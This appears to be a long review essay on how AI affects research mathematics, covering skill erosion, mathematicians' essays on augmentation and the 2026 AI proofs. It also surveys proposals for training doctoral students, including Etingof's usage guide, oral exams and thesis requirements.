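If the effect on skill depends on how people use AI, erosion is avoidable, but people may still not avoid it. Castellacci and colleagues argue that doctoral students short of time and money have good reason to copy AI's output unless their institution guides them. Respondents to the MIT survey described this pressure.

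### What carries over to research mathematics

No published experiment seems to have measured research mathematicians' ability to work unaided before and after they rely on AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of elite skill formation, comes a little closer than the classroom trials. It found that newer cohorts practise in a different style that is consistent with AI use, but it couldn't show that AI was the cause.

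Such an experiment would be hard to run. Colonoscopy suits this kind of research because each doctor does the same task hundreds of times and either finds an adenoma or doesn't. The Polish study needed 1,443 procedures to detect its fall of 6 percentage points. The organizers of First Proof estimated that a typical mathematician might create and settle a few questions like theirs in a year. If 19 mathematicians each settled five a year, collecting 1,443 results would take about fifteen years, and the questions would all be different.

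Researchers could test students more easily. They might take first-year doctoral students who are learning the same technique, let half of them use AI on the exercises, and six months later ask everyone to prove an unfamiliar lemma without AI. This would extend the Turkish trial to more advanced students and a longer period.

Until someone does this, the programming trial is probably the most applicable evidence, because researchers often have to learn an unfamiliar tool quickly. Dobriban had to do so with optimal transport, and he learned with AI much as the better group of programmers did. GPT-5's unreliability forced him to work that way, so he might have learned less with a more reliable model.

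As AI makes fewer errors, the erosion of skill matters less because people need less skill to use the output safely, but it also becomes more likely because they get less practice in finding errors. A mathematician who now meets one bad proof in four will stay alert, while one who meets one in a thousand may become worse at spotting them, like the Polish doctors on the days without their tool.

Colonoscopy is a poor guide to mathematical research, because spotting an adenoma depends on steady attention and a doctor who misses one gets no signal. A mathematician who can't prove a lemma knows it, so gradual skill decay should be easier to notice in mathematics, at least for people who still sometimes try to prove things without AI. The accountants' experience suggests that those who never try may lose skill without noticing.

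There is fairly good evidence that learners who rely on AI can fail to form a skill, and it applies most directly to students who have AI do their exercises. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is weak even in medicine and doesn't yet exist for mathematics.

### The calculator comparison

People who doubt that AI erodes mathematical skill often point out that earlier tools raised the same fears. Castellacci and colleagues give the usual examples, that calculators did not eliminate mathematical reasoning and spell-checkers did not eliminate literacy. They say the comparison may fail because a calculator does one narrow task and leaves the user to decide what to calculate and why, while generative AI can take over that reasoning too.

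In the unit-distance problem, for example, a calculator can compute that 10,000 to the power 3/2 is a million, but it can't supply the idea that produces the bound, which is to count the pairs of neighbours around each point. An LLM can supply that idea, carry out the count and write up the proof, so a student could complete the exercise without doing any part of it.

Calculators may have done little harm partly because children still learn arithmetic by hand before relying on them. Kearns and Roth draw this lesson when they compare training young researchers to teaching arithmetic in grade school without calculators. The comparison suggests that students need some practice without AI, so it doesn't support letting them use AI from the start.

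Kearns and Roth prefer to compare AI to compilers, which translate code written by people into machine instructions. After compilers spread in the early 1960s, most programmers stopped writing machine code, though the best still knew enough about the translation to reason about whether their programs were correct and fast. Mathematicians might likewise leave technical details to AI and think about larger questions.

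The comparison between AI and a compiler works only if AI is dependable. A programmer can ignore machine code because the compiler almost never gets it wrong, but in early 2026 AI's proofs were wrong about a quarter of the time. Lean makes the comparison much stronger because it settles whether a proof is correct. But programmers use a compiler to get a working program, whereas mathematicians usually want to learn from a proof why something is true, and Lean can't do that for them.

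### Skills that mathematicians may no longer need

Some skills disappear and few people miss them. Rinta-Kahila gives the example of satellite navigation, which has made people worse at finding their own way. In mathematics, Gowers used an AI system called Aristotle to formalize a complicated paper in Lean without needing to know any Lean. By the definitions used for the Turkish students, he failed to form a skill, though presumably he didn't want it.

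Kearns and Roth hope for a culture that values taste, the choice of problems and skill in modelling, and cares less about technical wizardry for its own sake. If mathematicians can have these without technical skill, losing that skill may not matter much. But their essay describes technical work as the way students acquire good taste. Students learn which problems are promising partly by getting lost in some that aren't. People who already have taste can give up the technical work without losing it, but beginners may not be able to skip that work.

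A mathematician who never developed a feeling for proofs might be unable to tell whether an AI's new definition is a good one, and no proof assistant would detect a bad one. Losing a sense of direction is different, because someone who has lost it can still tell whether they have arrived at the right house.

AI may eventually make that judgement better than people do. Gowers expects it to surpass humans at posing problems and building theories eventually, perhaps within two to three years but perhaps much later. People would then no longer need intuition to judge AI's output, so relying on AI would not destroy something that reliance depends on. Mathematicians could lose the skill without reducing the supply of theorems. Anyone who still objected would have to argue, as Collas does, that the purpose of the work is human understanding.

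## Whether AI makes expert mathematicians more capable

Kearns and Roth worried about people who don't yet have mathematical skill. Several essays published since the summer of 2025 argue that mathematicians who already have it can do more with AI than without. For this to count as augmentation, some part of the work has to stay with the mathematician. The essays differ on which part that is and why AI won't take it over too.

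### AI as a copilot

In *The Mathematician's Assistant*, Henkel (2025) compares AI to a copilot and the mathematician to the pilot, who sets the direction, judges the AI's suggestions and verifies every result. Henkel, who works at the University of Marburg and declares no conflict of interest, describes seven uses: generating ideas, searching the literature, analysing papers, translating between fields, working on proofs, talking through half-formed thoughts, and writing.

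His evidence dates from just before the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. In four competitions that asked only for a numerical answer, the best affordable models solved about 87% of the problems. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, the best of them scored about 32%. Olympiad problems are much harder, which explains part of the gap. But graders had also found a gap when they compared answers and proofs on the same problems. OpenAI's o3 often reached the right answer by a faulty argument, and it gave a valid proof nearly 30 percentage points less often than a correct answer.

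Models were also bad at finding their own mistakes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 92% of o3's proofs but only 79% of its own, so Henkel suggests having one model check another's work before a person does.

Errors like these are a reason to keep a mathematician in charge only for as long as AI makes them. Henkel thinks mathematicians may always be needed, and cites Dean and Naibo's argument that the logical structure of many important problems resists purely algorithmic solution. No program can decide every mathematical statement, but if a particular conjecture has a proof, a program that lists all possible proofs in order of length will eventually reach it. The obstacle is time, which also limits human mathematicians. To show that people will always be needed, the argument would have to identify some way of shortening the search that people can use and machines can't.

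Henkel considered the resolution of major conjectures by AI a distant prospect. Eight months later, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

### Deciding what AI is for

In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (March 2026), Avigad wrote that AI would soon prove theorems better than people can and that it was also moving towards insight and generalization. He expected mathematicians to keep deciding what to use it for and to keep teaching students. He thinks this role will last however reliable AI becomes, because AI is a technology and people have to choose how to use it. He adds that mathematics helps people keep control of their own decisions, because it lets them put precise questions to an AI and demand answers they can check.

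Avigad directs an institute that the US National Science Foundation launched to promote these tools, and he writes that he may be complicit in the disruption they cause. One of his examples shows that much depends on who makes the decisions.

In early 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, and Maryna Viazovska began to formalize her proof of which arrangement packs equal spheres most densely in eight dimensions. Volunteers joined, and the team also accepted code written by AI, which it revised to meet its own standards. Then Math Inc., a company that had been contributing, stopped communicating and used its AI agent, Gauss, to finish the formal proof. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so Avigad calls the formalization by itself close to worthless. The team had wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later work, and its leaders feared that nobody would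 do this once the company declared the project finished.

Math Inc. has since agreed to credit the team and help improve the code. Avigad wants mathematicians to "own" the use of AI in their subject, but in this case Math Inc. owned the AI, and the mathematicians could only negotiate with the company.

### Correct proofs that teach little

Tanya Klowden and Terence Tao argue in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026) that validity is only one part of a proof's value. Klowden's background is in the study of art, and Tao has published research with mathematicians at Google DeepMind.

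For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². A reader can prove this by algebra, since adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². Picturing a square that grows by an L-shaped border also proves it and shows why odd numbers appear, and most people learn more from the picture than from the algebra.

Klowden and Tao say that experienced readers get a first impression of a proof, a kind of smell, before they check it. This impression depends partly on whether they can tell the key steps from the routine ones. An AI trained only for correctness could write "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal test but give little insight.

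They expect AI to take over much of the deduction and tedious calculation, while mathematicians pay more attention to motivation, experimental evidence and the false starts behind a result. Computers can't easily check how well a model does this second kind of work, so developers can't easily train it with rewards. Like Gowers, they note that published proofs leave out the failed attempts that a model could learn from. Both obstacles depend on how developers train AI now, and may change.

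For the medium term, Klowden and Tao recommend letting AI produce new work only where people or proof assistants can verify it. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets this condition, but only for correctness.

They also consider a future in which AI matches experts in every practical respect. People know that the Earth is not the centre of the universe and still care about it more than about other planets. Mathematicians could likewise accept that human intelligence is one kind among several and still care most about what humans understand. This argument gives people a reason to value human mathematics, but it doesn't show that anyone will need a mathematician's help.

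David Bessis, who left academic mathematics and founded a machine-learning startup, takes up Thurston's view that mathematics produces understanding, not just theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he describes his best theorem, which he never wrote up. He announced it in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would develop it. He now thinks that claiming the result removed the incentive for anyone else to do that. OpenAI's October release put hundreds of results in a similar position, because a mathematician who explains one of them can't claim to have proved it first.

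### What remains satisfying

In his August 2026 essay *Math after AI*, Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, tells mathematicians not to hope that AI is inherently incapable of posing problems, writing exposition or building theories. For a long time his favourite activity was staring at a blank sheet of paper and thinking about mathematics, and he feels both excitement and grief at the change. Barak joined OpenAI in 2024, though he doesn't mention the company in the essay.

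Barak therefore needs other reasons for expecting human mathematicians to have a role. One is education, which he thinks people will need to keep control of their future as AI becomes more powerful. Another is that nobody can predict which research will prove useful. In 1940 G. H. Hardy thought it very unlikely that anyone would find a warlike use for number theory for many years, but number theory later became the basis of public-key cryptography. If AI systems replaced human scholars, it could take decades to find out whether the systems had chosen research directions as well as the scholars would have. Barak also thinks that research driven by curiosity is good in itself.

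He believes that people can keep up with what AI discovers, because better abstractions let them understand more with the same brains. Undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, for example, which rests on centuries of work. He accepts that readers may not follow every step of a proof, just as nobody checks how a computer multiplied two large numbers.

Proof digestion may not satisfy people who enjoy working problems out from scratch. Reading a clear account of an AI's discovery gives them the pleasure of understanding it, but not of finding it. More than half of the respondents to the MIT survey didn't want a career in proof digestion.

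Chess is thriving even though no grandmaster has been able to beat the best engines for decades, which offers mathematicians some comfort. Klowden and Tao note that players train with engines and use them to re-examine old theories. Avigad finds this comfort small. Schools don't require chess from kindergarten through high school, as they do mathematics, and it's hard to earn a living as a chess tutor. Universities employ mathematicians partly because students in engineering, business and other fields have to take their courses, and departments in those fields may stop requiring the courses if AI can do the exercises. AI could therefore make every mathematician more capable while leaving work for far fewer of them.

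### A classification of attitudes

Mathematicians' opinions range more widely than these essays do. Shurui Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, sorts them into eight groups in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). He takes most of the names from Cixin Liu's science-fiction novels, in which humanity waits four centuries for a fleet of superior aliens.

- Adventists think that AI has already superseded human mathematics.
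- Redemptionists want mathematicians to put their effort into improving AI.
- Triumphalists expect AI to reach a ceiling or lose its investors, so that people regain the lead.
- Capitulationists believe that human mathematics has a future but see none for themselves, and embrace AI to make a living.
- The Protracted-War school looks for things that AI still does badly, such as exposition and theory-building, and works on those.
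- Wallfacers keep their ideas secret until the work is finished.
- Wanderers do mathematics for the pleasure of understanding it.
- The Steam faction expects an industrial revolution, with mass production of mathematics.

Liu calls the labels caricatures and doesn't estimate how many people each fits. He builds AI agents that prove theorems, so he has a stake in how mathematicians receive them.

The groups overlap because some labels describe a forecast about AI and others describe a way of responding to it. A postdoc who expects AI to stay weak at building theories, hides every unfinished idea and does mathematics mainly for pleasure would belong to three groups. Henkel relies on AI's errors, which puts him close to the Protracted-War school. Barak's warning applies directly to that school, whose members will have nothing left to do if AI no longer has weaknesses.

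### The results of autumn 2026

In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author published *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* on Schneier's website. They wrote that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

They sorted AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was hard to find but easy to check. They thought an expert in algebraic number theory who had deliberately looked for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture would probably have found one. No AI had yet developed a substantial new theory to solve a problem. Schneier and his co-author expected that to change, and guessed it would be "sooner rather than later".

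OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result within weeks, and Alpöge's proof followed in November. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of another famous conjecture, Valiant's VP≠VNP, an algebraic relative of the P≠NP problem. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. By then, the August article's judgement of who is better at proving theorems was out of date.

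The article's point about new theories is harder to settle. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an experiment that Peter Sarnak has proposed. An AI would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without the theory that people had built up before Pierre Deligne proved it in 1974. If the AI succeeded, it would probably have had to invent a good deal of theory itself.

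Some experts revised their opinions quickly. Hugo Duminil-Copin said in an interview published in December 2025 that he found AI useful mainly for writing and transcription, but in August 2026 he said the best models surpassed him on some tasks.

Scott Aaronson, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, changed his mind even more. In September 2025 he described getting help from GPT-5 with a proof in quantum complexity theory. He told the model why its answer was wrong, it tried again, and after a few rounds he had what he needed. AI couldn't write the whole paper, but it could help an expert who was stuck. Aaronson suggested calling this a "sweet spot" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

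A year later, one week after the Navier-Stokes announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that if he proved another theorem, he expected it to be for enjoyment or edification, not "because I'm actually needed to prove it".

This is one person's forecast about whether anyone will need his proofs, not whether he can still find them. It could come true even if AI helps him become a better mathematician. But the sweet spot existed because the AI could not reach a correct proof without an expert, and he no longer expected an expert to be necessary.

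That November, AI proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the two had already worked out what it would imply. If it was true, quantum computers solving yes-or-no problems could not, for most inputs, get by with consulting the input vastly fewer times than classical computers.

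### What experts still add

Liu gives a rare comparison of an AI agent working with and without expert help. Pharos, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, took just under 20 hours to find a new proof of a known result in algebraic geometry with no human intervention. When experts gave it hints at the start, it found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes, 42% less time. These were single runs, so luck may explain some of the difference. GPT-6 Astra in its ordinary web interface had failed on the same problem even after many rounds of expert guidance, so the agent software around the model made more difference than the experts did.

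Experts added more in a project on matroids, structures that generalize independence in geometry and algebra. Mathematicians had conjectured that certain polynomials attached to matroids have only real roots, and that their coefficients are log-concave, meaning the square of each coefficient is at least the product of its two neighbours. Rethlas, an earlier agent, found a counterexample to the conjecture about roots in just under five hours. The experts turned its construction into a general method and found polynomials whose coefficients fall and then rise again. Either conjecture would have ruled out that pattern, so both were false. However, the experts had asked the agent only about the roots, so it may have been able to do more.

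In another project, AI supplied part of a theory. Alec Shelley and Henry Bosch had similar bounds for a problem about networks of geodesics and a problem about a form of billiards. Bosch suggested that a common framework might cover both. Within an hour, Pharos had produced a manuscript that included the definition the framework depends on. A human came up with the name "collision systems", and Shelley and Bosch then spent several days using Claude to simplify and clarify the proof. The theory is modest compared with what Sarnak's experiment would require, but mathematicians who rely on AI being unable to invent definitions have reason to take it seriously.

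### Whether augmentation is temporary

Whether AI makes expert mathematicians more capable probably depends on their aim. An AI that can find a proof alone makes their help unnecessary if the aim is to prove a theorem. But mathematicians who want to understand something have to do that themselves, and a better AI should be better at teaching them. Pixton's gain in understanding was small in 2026, but it could grow as AI gets better at explaining.

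AI can also encourage people to learn things they would otherwise have left alone. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes AI as making it easier for people to follow their curiosity slightly outside their specialty. Neckrasov, the graduate student who uses AI to find the results he needs in unfamiliar areas, is an example.

After OpenAI's October release, Aaronson added a note to *The Mathocalypse* (2026) arguing that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could find many uses for them. He saw this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people were happy for AI to do the understanding and applying as well.

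Choosing which questions to study may also remain human work. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), every AI result on its list began with mathematicians who cared about the question. But AI companies have mostly given their models problems that mathematicians had already posed, so the list can't show how well AI would choose questions.

Mark Braverman of Princeton argues that most theorems have no direct practical use and matter only because people value them, so mathematicians have to reconsider what they value when proofs become easy to produce. His paper, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), appeared two weeks after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Braverman considers this reassessment part of the job, though outsiders may call it moving the goalposts. He compares mathematicians to gold appraisers, whom nobody would accuse of moving the goalposts if someone invented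 alchemy and the price of gold collapsed.

Braverman's argument is persuasive about deciding what people care about, but less so about predicting which questions will lead to a rich theory. Gowers already expects AI to surpass people at posing problems.

Exposition looks less secure, because Tao expects AI to get much better at it. He puts more weight on other mathematicians digesting a result, which neither its authors nor their tools can do for them. He attributes AI's success to this work, since models learned from theories that people had rebuilt over centuries. Liu also ranks people by their contribution to human understanding of an AI-assisted proof. He puts those who understand and explain the proof first, those who used AI to find it second, and those who build the tools, including himself, far below both.

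All of this requires enough people who can do mathematics well. Braverman thinks that a community can credibly judge what matters only if many of its members actively do mathematics, and there are only about 8,000 research mathematicians in American universities. Aaronson, Avigad, Barak, Braverman and Tao all learned to do research before AI could prove a new theorem, but their successors will have to learn when AI can already solve the problems that supervisors used to set.

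## Proposals for training doctoral students

Tao writes in his congress essay that teachers will need to restrict AI quite tightly when they train young mathematicians, because producing correct homework doesn't turn a student into a mathematician. He doesn't say how supervisors should restrict it.

Ken Ono gave students a blunter warning on 10 September 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result. Ono, a mathematician who left academia for the AI start-up Axiom Math, spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley. He told the students that the profession they were graduating into might not exist, and added, "You need to brace." Quanta Magazine's math editor, who was in the room, says the audience was angry and interrupted every slide with questions. One person wasn't sure what they were meant to take away from it.

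Some supervisors don't know what to tell students. According to Koberda's *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students. He worries that a conventional project begun now could prepare a student for a career that may no longer exist in recognizable form.

Other mathematicians have written rules and advice, most of it between May and October 2026. They disagree about when a student may use AI, how to test what the student understands, what problem a supervisor should set, and what a thesis must show.

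### When a student may use AI

Pavel Etingof, a professor at MIT, wrote one of the first guides to using AI for young mathematicians, *Use of AI in mathematical research* (Etingof, 2026). He tells them to use AI to know more mathematics, so they should keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with it. If they use its output in a paper, he says they must check every detail, rewrite the argument in their own way and be able to explain all of it on the spot. His more specific advice in the May 2026 version covers most of a research project.

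| Stage | Do | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Ask for sources, extra exercises or a fuller explanation of a proof in a book | Have AI solve the exercises your adviser set |
| Finding questions | Upload your project description and draft, and ask for possible questions with first steps | Start on one before searching the literature and, preferably, asking your adviser |
| Exploring | Have AI write code that produces examples and data | Trust AI with a serious computation when you could run code yourself |
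| Proving | Try the problem first, or ask for a hint; have a second model look for errors before you read a proof | Treat agreement between models as strong evidence, or cite a reference you haven't checked |
| Writing | Get help with LaTeX and diagrams, and have about ten pages at a time proofread | Paste in large pieces of unpolished AI text |
| Credit and privacy | State which models you used and what they did | Upload unpublished material without its owner's permission |

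Etingof's main argument for using AI in research is that it lets mathematicians take more of the many illuminating steps they skip because the work is too laborious. They constantly weigh how much a step would teach them against how hard it is. One such step, according to Andrew Sutherland, who wrote parts of the guide, is working out how to generate examples for an abstract question. Writing, testing and speeding up the code might once have been a research project in itself.

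Etingof insists that students keep up with the mathematics because AI makes mistakes and because the purpose is for students to learn and enjoy mathematics. The first reason has weakened since May, when he warned that models were not so good at producing really original mathematics. The second doesn't depend on how good the models are. He compares a student who has AI do the exercises to a marathon runner who trains on a motorcycle.

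Manuel Rivera, an associate professor at Purdue University, is stricter. In *Statement on AI usage for PhD students*, Rivera (2026) requires his students to tell him whether and how they use AI, either at meetings or in whatever they send him. He doesn't forbid it, but he strongly recommends limiting it during the PhD. He would also like students to think about a question before they look at the literature or ask a colleague for the solution.

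Joshua Siktar, a visiting professor at Texas A&M, starts from the opposite attitude. In *How to welcome LLM use into student research mentorship* (2026), he makes the mentor responsible for setting guidelines and wants students to document everything, including which model they used. He accepts that sensible guidelines will vary with the field and the mentor.

Proofs and Prompts, a group of researchers in symplectic geometry, leaves more of the choice to students. Its *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026) advises supervisors to support each student's inclination and neither ban AI nor impose it, but tells students that ignoring AI is not an option. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that "there is no button to opt out", though they respect people who choose not to use AI.

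These positions conflict less than they seem to. As Koberda points out, even a mathematician who never uses AI now works in a world where it is hard to tell from a finished theorem how much of the work a person did. A student who declines to use AI still has to choose a problem and look for a job in that world.

Koberda's general principle is that offloading a task to AI is productive if it removes drudgery and leaves the student's competence intact, but premature if doing the task would have built that competence. He suggests that students alternate between an independent mode, without AI, and an augmented mode, in which they may use it even aggressively. His reason for the independent mode is that a programme can't tell whether a student has acquired an ability while AI is doing the work for them, not that working without AI is morally better.

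This principle is hard to apply. For example, Etingof's guide encourages students to hand over the computing of small cases to AI. But a beginner may notice the pattern while working out the first ten cases, and would find it hard to know that in advance.

An MIT committee (2026) concluded in August that no single rule would suit the whole university. A first-year student still building basic skills is in a different position from a doctoral candidate who uses AI to speed up a literature review in a field they know deeply. The committee wants MIT to provide a menu of policies for departments and instructors to choose from, with reasons that students can understand.

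### How to test what a student understands

None of these rules is easy to enforce. Instructors told the MIT committee that policing unauthorized AI use was harming their relationships with students, and students said they feared false accusations. The committee also learned that software for detecting AI text is quite unreliable.

In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, David Glickenstein (2026) of the University of Arizona puts more weight on the design of examinations. The paper uses Corbin and colleagues' (2025) distinction between rules that students have to choose to follow and changes to the assessment itself. A supervised exam depends much less on students' honesty than a ban on AI in homework does.

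Glickenstein would normally keep AI out of timed qualifying exams, which students must pass before they begin a dissertation. He would give perhaps 20 to 30% of the exam to questions that test judgement, such as finding the flaw in a proof or repairing a false theorem. In one of his sample questions, a student claims that if a sequence of functions converges at every point, and the areas under their graphs also converge, then the functions must converge uniformly, meaning at a common rate everywhere. The candidate must evaluate the claim, give a counterexample if it is false, and state a nearby theorem that is true.

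The powers x, x², x³ and so on, for x between 0 and 1, are a counterexample. They shrink to 0 at every x below 1 but stay at 1 when x = 1. The area under the nth power is 1/(n + 1), which also shrinks to 0. But for every n, some x below 1 has an nth power of 1/2, so the convergence isn't uniform. Dini's theorem, a similar statement that is true, says that convergence is uniform when continuous functions decrease at each point of a closed interval towards a continuous limit. Here the limit jumps at 1. A candidate who has memorized Dini's theorem might prove it perfectly and still not notice that this jump makes uniform convergence fail.

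In oral exams, Glickenstein would ask candidates exactly where a proof uses a given hypothesis, which example shows that the hypothesis can't be dropped, and what they would try next if the approach failed. Rivera similarly questions students at ordinary meetings about every claim they make, down to first principles. Etingof and Gerovitch also want oral exams to supplement supervised written tests. They want better evidence of what students have mastered, and don't expect to prevent all dishonesty.

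Oral exams have their own weaknesses. Koberda notes that personality, language, disability and nerves all affect performance, so he would count the exam as one piece of evidence among several. A student who has carefully studied an AI's proof may also answer every question about it well. This shows that the student understands the proof, but it is little evidence that they could have found it or a similar one. To test that, the examiner has to set a new problem, and an hour gives the student little time to do research on it.

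### What problem a supervisor should set

The symplectic geometers advise supervisors to check whether AI can quickly solve a problem before setting it, just as supervisors would check the recent literature. The geometers expect thesis topics to become more open-ended as a result. Because students will have AI's help with technical questions, examiners will probably demand more independence and creativity and a broader knowledge of mathematics.

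This is sensible advice for choosing thesis topics, but it could work badly for choosing first problems. If supervisors discard everything that AI can solve, they may leave beginners with only the open-ended problems that students used to tackle last.

One proposal is to stop expecting training problems to produce new results. Etingof and Gerovitch think that problem solving will decline as professional output but remain essential for training. They recommend learning by discovery in the style of Alekseev's *Abel's Theorem in Problems and Solutions*, which leads readers through exercises to the theorem that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five. Readers do most of the work of proving a result that is already known. The drawback is that a student who spends a year this way has no publication from it, at least under the present system.

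Supervisors also need students less than they used to. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026) describes scientists who try out ideas on AI as they once did on a student or junior collaborator, and get a reply in minutes instead of a week. Students then miss the stage at which a vague idea becomes a definite problem. The essay draws on conversations about science in general, but the habit seems at least as tempting in mathematics, where testing an idea doesn't require a laboratory.

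Some MIT instructors told the committee that they were considering using AI agents instead of undergraduates as research assistants. The committee replied that the apparent inefficiency of involving learners is "a feature, not a bug", and that research at a university is also an apprenticeship.

Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, who direct research and administration at PRIMES, MIT's research programme for high-school students, propose a small laboratory that would bring students back into that early stage. Etingof and Gerovitch describe how it would work:

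1. A faculty member and a group of students with a shared background meet and brainstorm, and the students take notes.
2. The faculty member gives the notes to an AI and asks for a response.
3. The group studies, checks and discusses the response, with different students concentrating on different parts.
4. They write up the ideas in a shared document and keep revising it, with comments from one another, the faculty member and the AI.

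They would judge the lab by the mathematics it produced and by how much its members had grown. Its best feature is probably that students have to commit to their own ideas before they see the AI's. One respondent to the MIT survey had trouble with the reverse order, finding it hard to think of a sixth idea after AI had supplied five. Dividing up the checking is riskier, because a student who examines only one lemma may finish the project without understanding the theorem. The group discussion would have to make up for that.

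The lab would also give students other people to talk to. The symplectic geometers warn against leaving a student alone with the AI, and ask for regular, in-depth discussions with the supervisor and other mathematicians.

### What a thesis must show

Koberda thinks an original theorem in a thesis is no longer enough to show its author's skill. He would still ordinarily expect a substantive mathematical contribution, but he would also want other evidence of skill. The student would explain where the problem and the ideas came from, which approaches failed, how the result fits into the wider field, and what other mathematicians should learn from it. A student who had used AI would also state which tasks it did and how the student checked them.

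The defence, in which the student answers examiners' questions about the thesis, would count for more than it often does now. Examiners might change a hypothesis and ask what fails, have the student reconstruct part of an argument, or ask for a comparison with another approach. The symplectic geometers also want the defence to be long enough to establish that the student has full command of every new result, and they insist that the student know in advance what examiners will expect.

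Etingof and Gerovitch go further and argue that a thesis need not contain the first proof of anything, because its originality can lie in ideas, methods, questions, connections or synthesis. They could pass without hesitation a thesis in which a student takes a correct but unreadable AI proof, finds the two ideas that make it work, and explains them so well that other people start using them. It is less clear whether this thesis would pass under Koberda's model, although he too wants universities to give much more recognition to exposition and synthesis.

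There is more agreement about the text of the thesis. The symplectic geometers say that a text produced by AI can't be a thesis manuscript, and they advise students to record their prompts and the answers in something like a lab notebook. Glickenstein would have the student's committee approve particular uses of AI early on, and would exclude any mathematical claim that the student can't defend independently. He rates AI-generated exposition as high-risk in a dissertation, because changing the wording of mathematics can change its content. He discloses in his own paper that he used an AI model to draft prose for it, and says that he revised all of that prose and takes full responsibility.

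Existing university rules on AI vary widely. Glickenstein reports that Notre Dame's mathematics department prohibits AI-generated content in theses unless the student has approval under specified conditions. Oxford's Mathematical Institute allows master's students to use AI for literature searches, grammar and help with code, but not for substantive writing. Illinois State requires students to disclose all AI use in a thesis to their committee.

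### A first project under two sets of rules

A natural extension of the unit distance problem shows what these rules would mean in practice. In the plane, two points have at most two common neighbours at distance one, so n points have at most roughly n to the power 3/2 unit distances. A supervisor could ask a new student how far this argument extends, first to three dimensions and then to four. Mathematicians have known the answers for decades, and a supervisor who followed the symplectic geometers and tried the question on an LLM would reject it as a thesis topic, but it would still make a good training problem.

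A student following Rivera's advice would begin without AI or the literature. The old argument fails at once, because in space the points one unit from both P and Q can form a whole circle. After some days the student might think of using three points. At most two points can be one unit from all three, because three different spheres of radius one have at most two points in common.

The student can now count triples of neighbours where the old proof counted pairs. A point with d neighbours links about d³/6 triples, so if every point has d neighbours, all n points together link about nd³/6. There are only about n³/6 triples, and at most two points can link each one. So d³ is at most about 2n², and the number of unit distances, nd/2, grows no faster than n to the power 5/3. At the next meeting Rivera might ask why three of these spheres can't share a whole circle. (Any given circle lies on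 at most two spheres of radius one, with their centres on either side of it.)

In four dimensions the student would naturally try groups of four points, then five, and fail each time. These attempts fail because of two circles around the origin, both of radius 1/√2, one in the plane of the first two coordinates and the other in the plane of the last two. The squared distance between a point on one circle and a point on the other is 1/2 + 1/2, so the distance is one. Any set of points on the first circle therefore has every point of the second as a common neighbour. With half the points on each circle, n points have n²/4 unit distances, so no bound like the earlier ones can hold. A student who works out why the lemma keeps failing has more or less found this construction.

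Under Etingof's guide, the student would also try the problem first, but could then ask an LLM for a hint. The hint "count triples" would be enough for the student to write the three-dimensional proof that afternoon. For four dimensions, they might ask the model to prove or disprove a similar bound. It would probably produce the two-circle construction immediately, since it is well known, and the student could check it in one line. The student could explain the example on the spot, acknowledge the model and comply with the guide without any idea how a person would come to think of two circles.

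On the other hand, this student might have two weeks left over. They could ask what happens if distance means the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps between two points. Then n points can have n²/4 unit distances even in the plane, if half of them lie on a vertical segment at most one unit long and the other half lie on a copy of it one unit to the right. Comparing the two examples, the student might ask which notions of distance allow two large sets with every point of one exactly one unit from every point of the other. This question is more open-ended, and is the kind the symplectic geometers expect students to work on.

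Both students could answer an examiner's questions about the circles. Anything the first student gained from the failed attempts would be more likely to show in how soon they suspected a counterexample on a new problem where the obvious lemma is false.

Etingof advises against AI for exercises but allows it in research, so his advice for a first project depends on which of the two it counts as. The PRIMES rules, *AI use*, leave the decision to the mentor, whose permission students need before they ask AI to brainstorm approaches, propose counterexamples or outline a proof. A mentor who had set the problem so that the student would learn from failed attempts would have told the second student to wait.

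### Staff time, competition and the lack of trials

Almost every proposal would give professors more work. If a department with 20 new students a year gave each of them one extra hour-long oral exam with three examiners, the exams would take 60 hours of faculty time a year, not counting preparation. Frequent meetings, longer defences and faculty-led labs would take much more. The MIT committee expects redesigning courses to take instructors significant time and effort. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, concedes that many of its recommended changes may temporarily burden faculty, but considers them necessary, especially for students and young colleagues.

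"Temporarily" may be optimistic, because a department designs a new exam once but has to hold it every year. Data & Society observes that once research can advance without students' labour, a supervisor has to choose to involve them even though doing so is slower. Professors could spend any time AI saves them on their students, but these proposals don't require it.

Students who accept strict rules still face the pressure to keep up that respondents to the MIT survey described. The symplectic geometers leave the choice to students, which does nothing to relieve this pressure. To reduce inequality among students who use AI, they ask universities, rather than students or supervisors, to pay for subscriptions and hardware.

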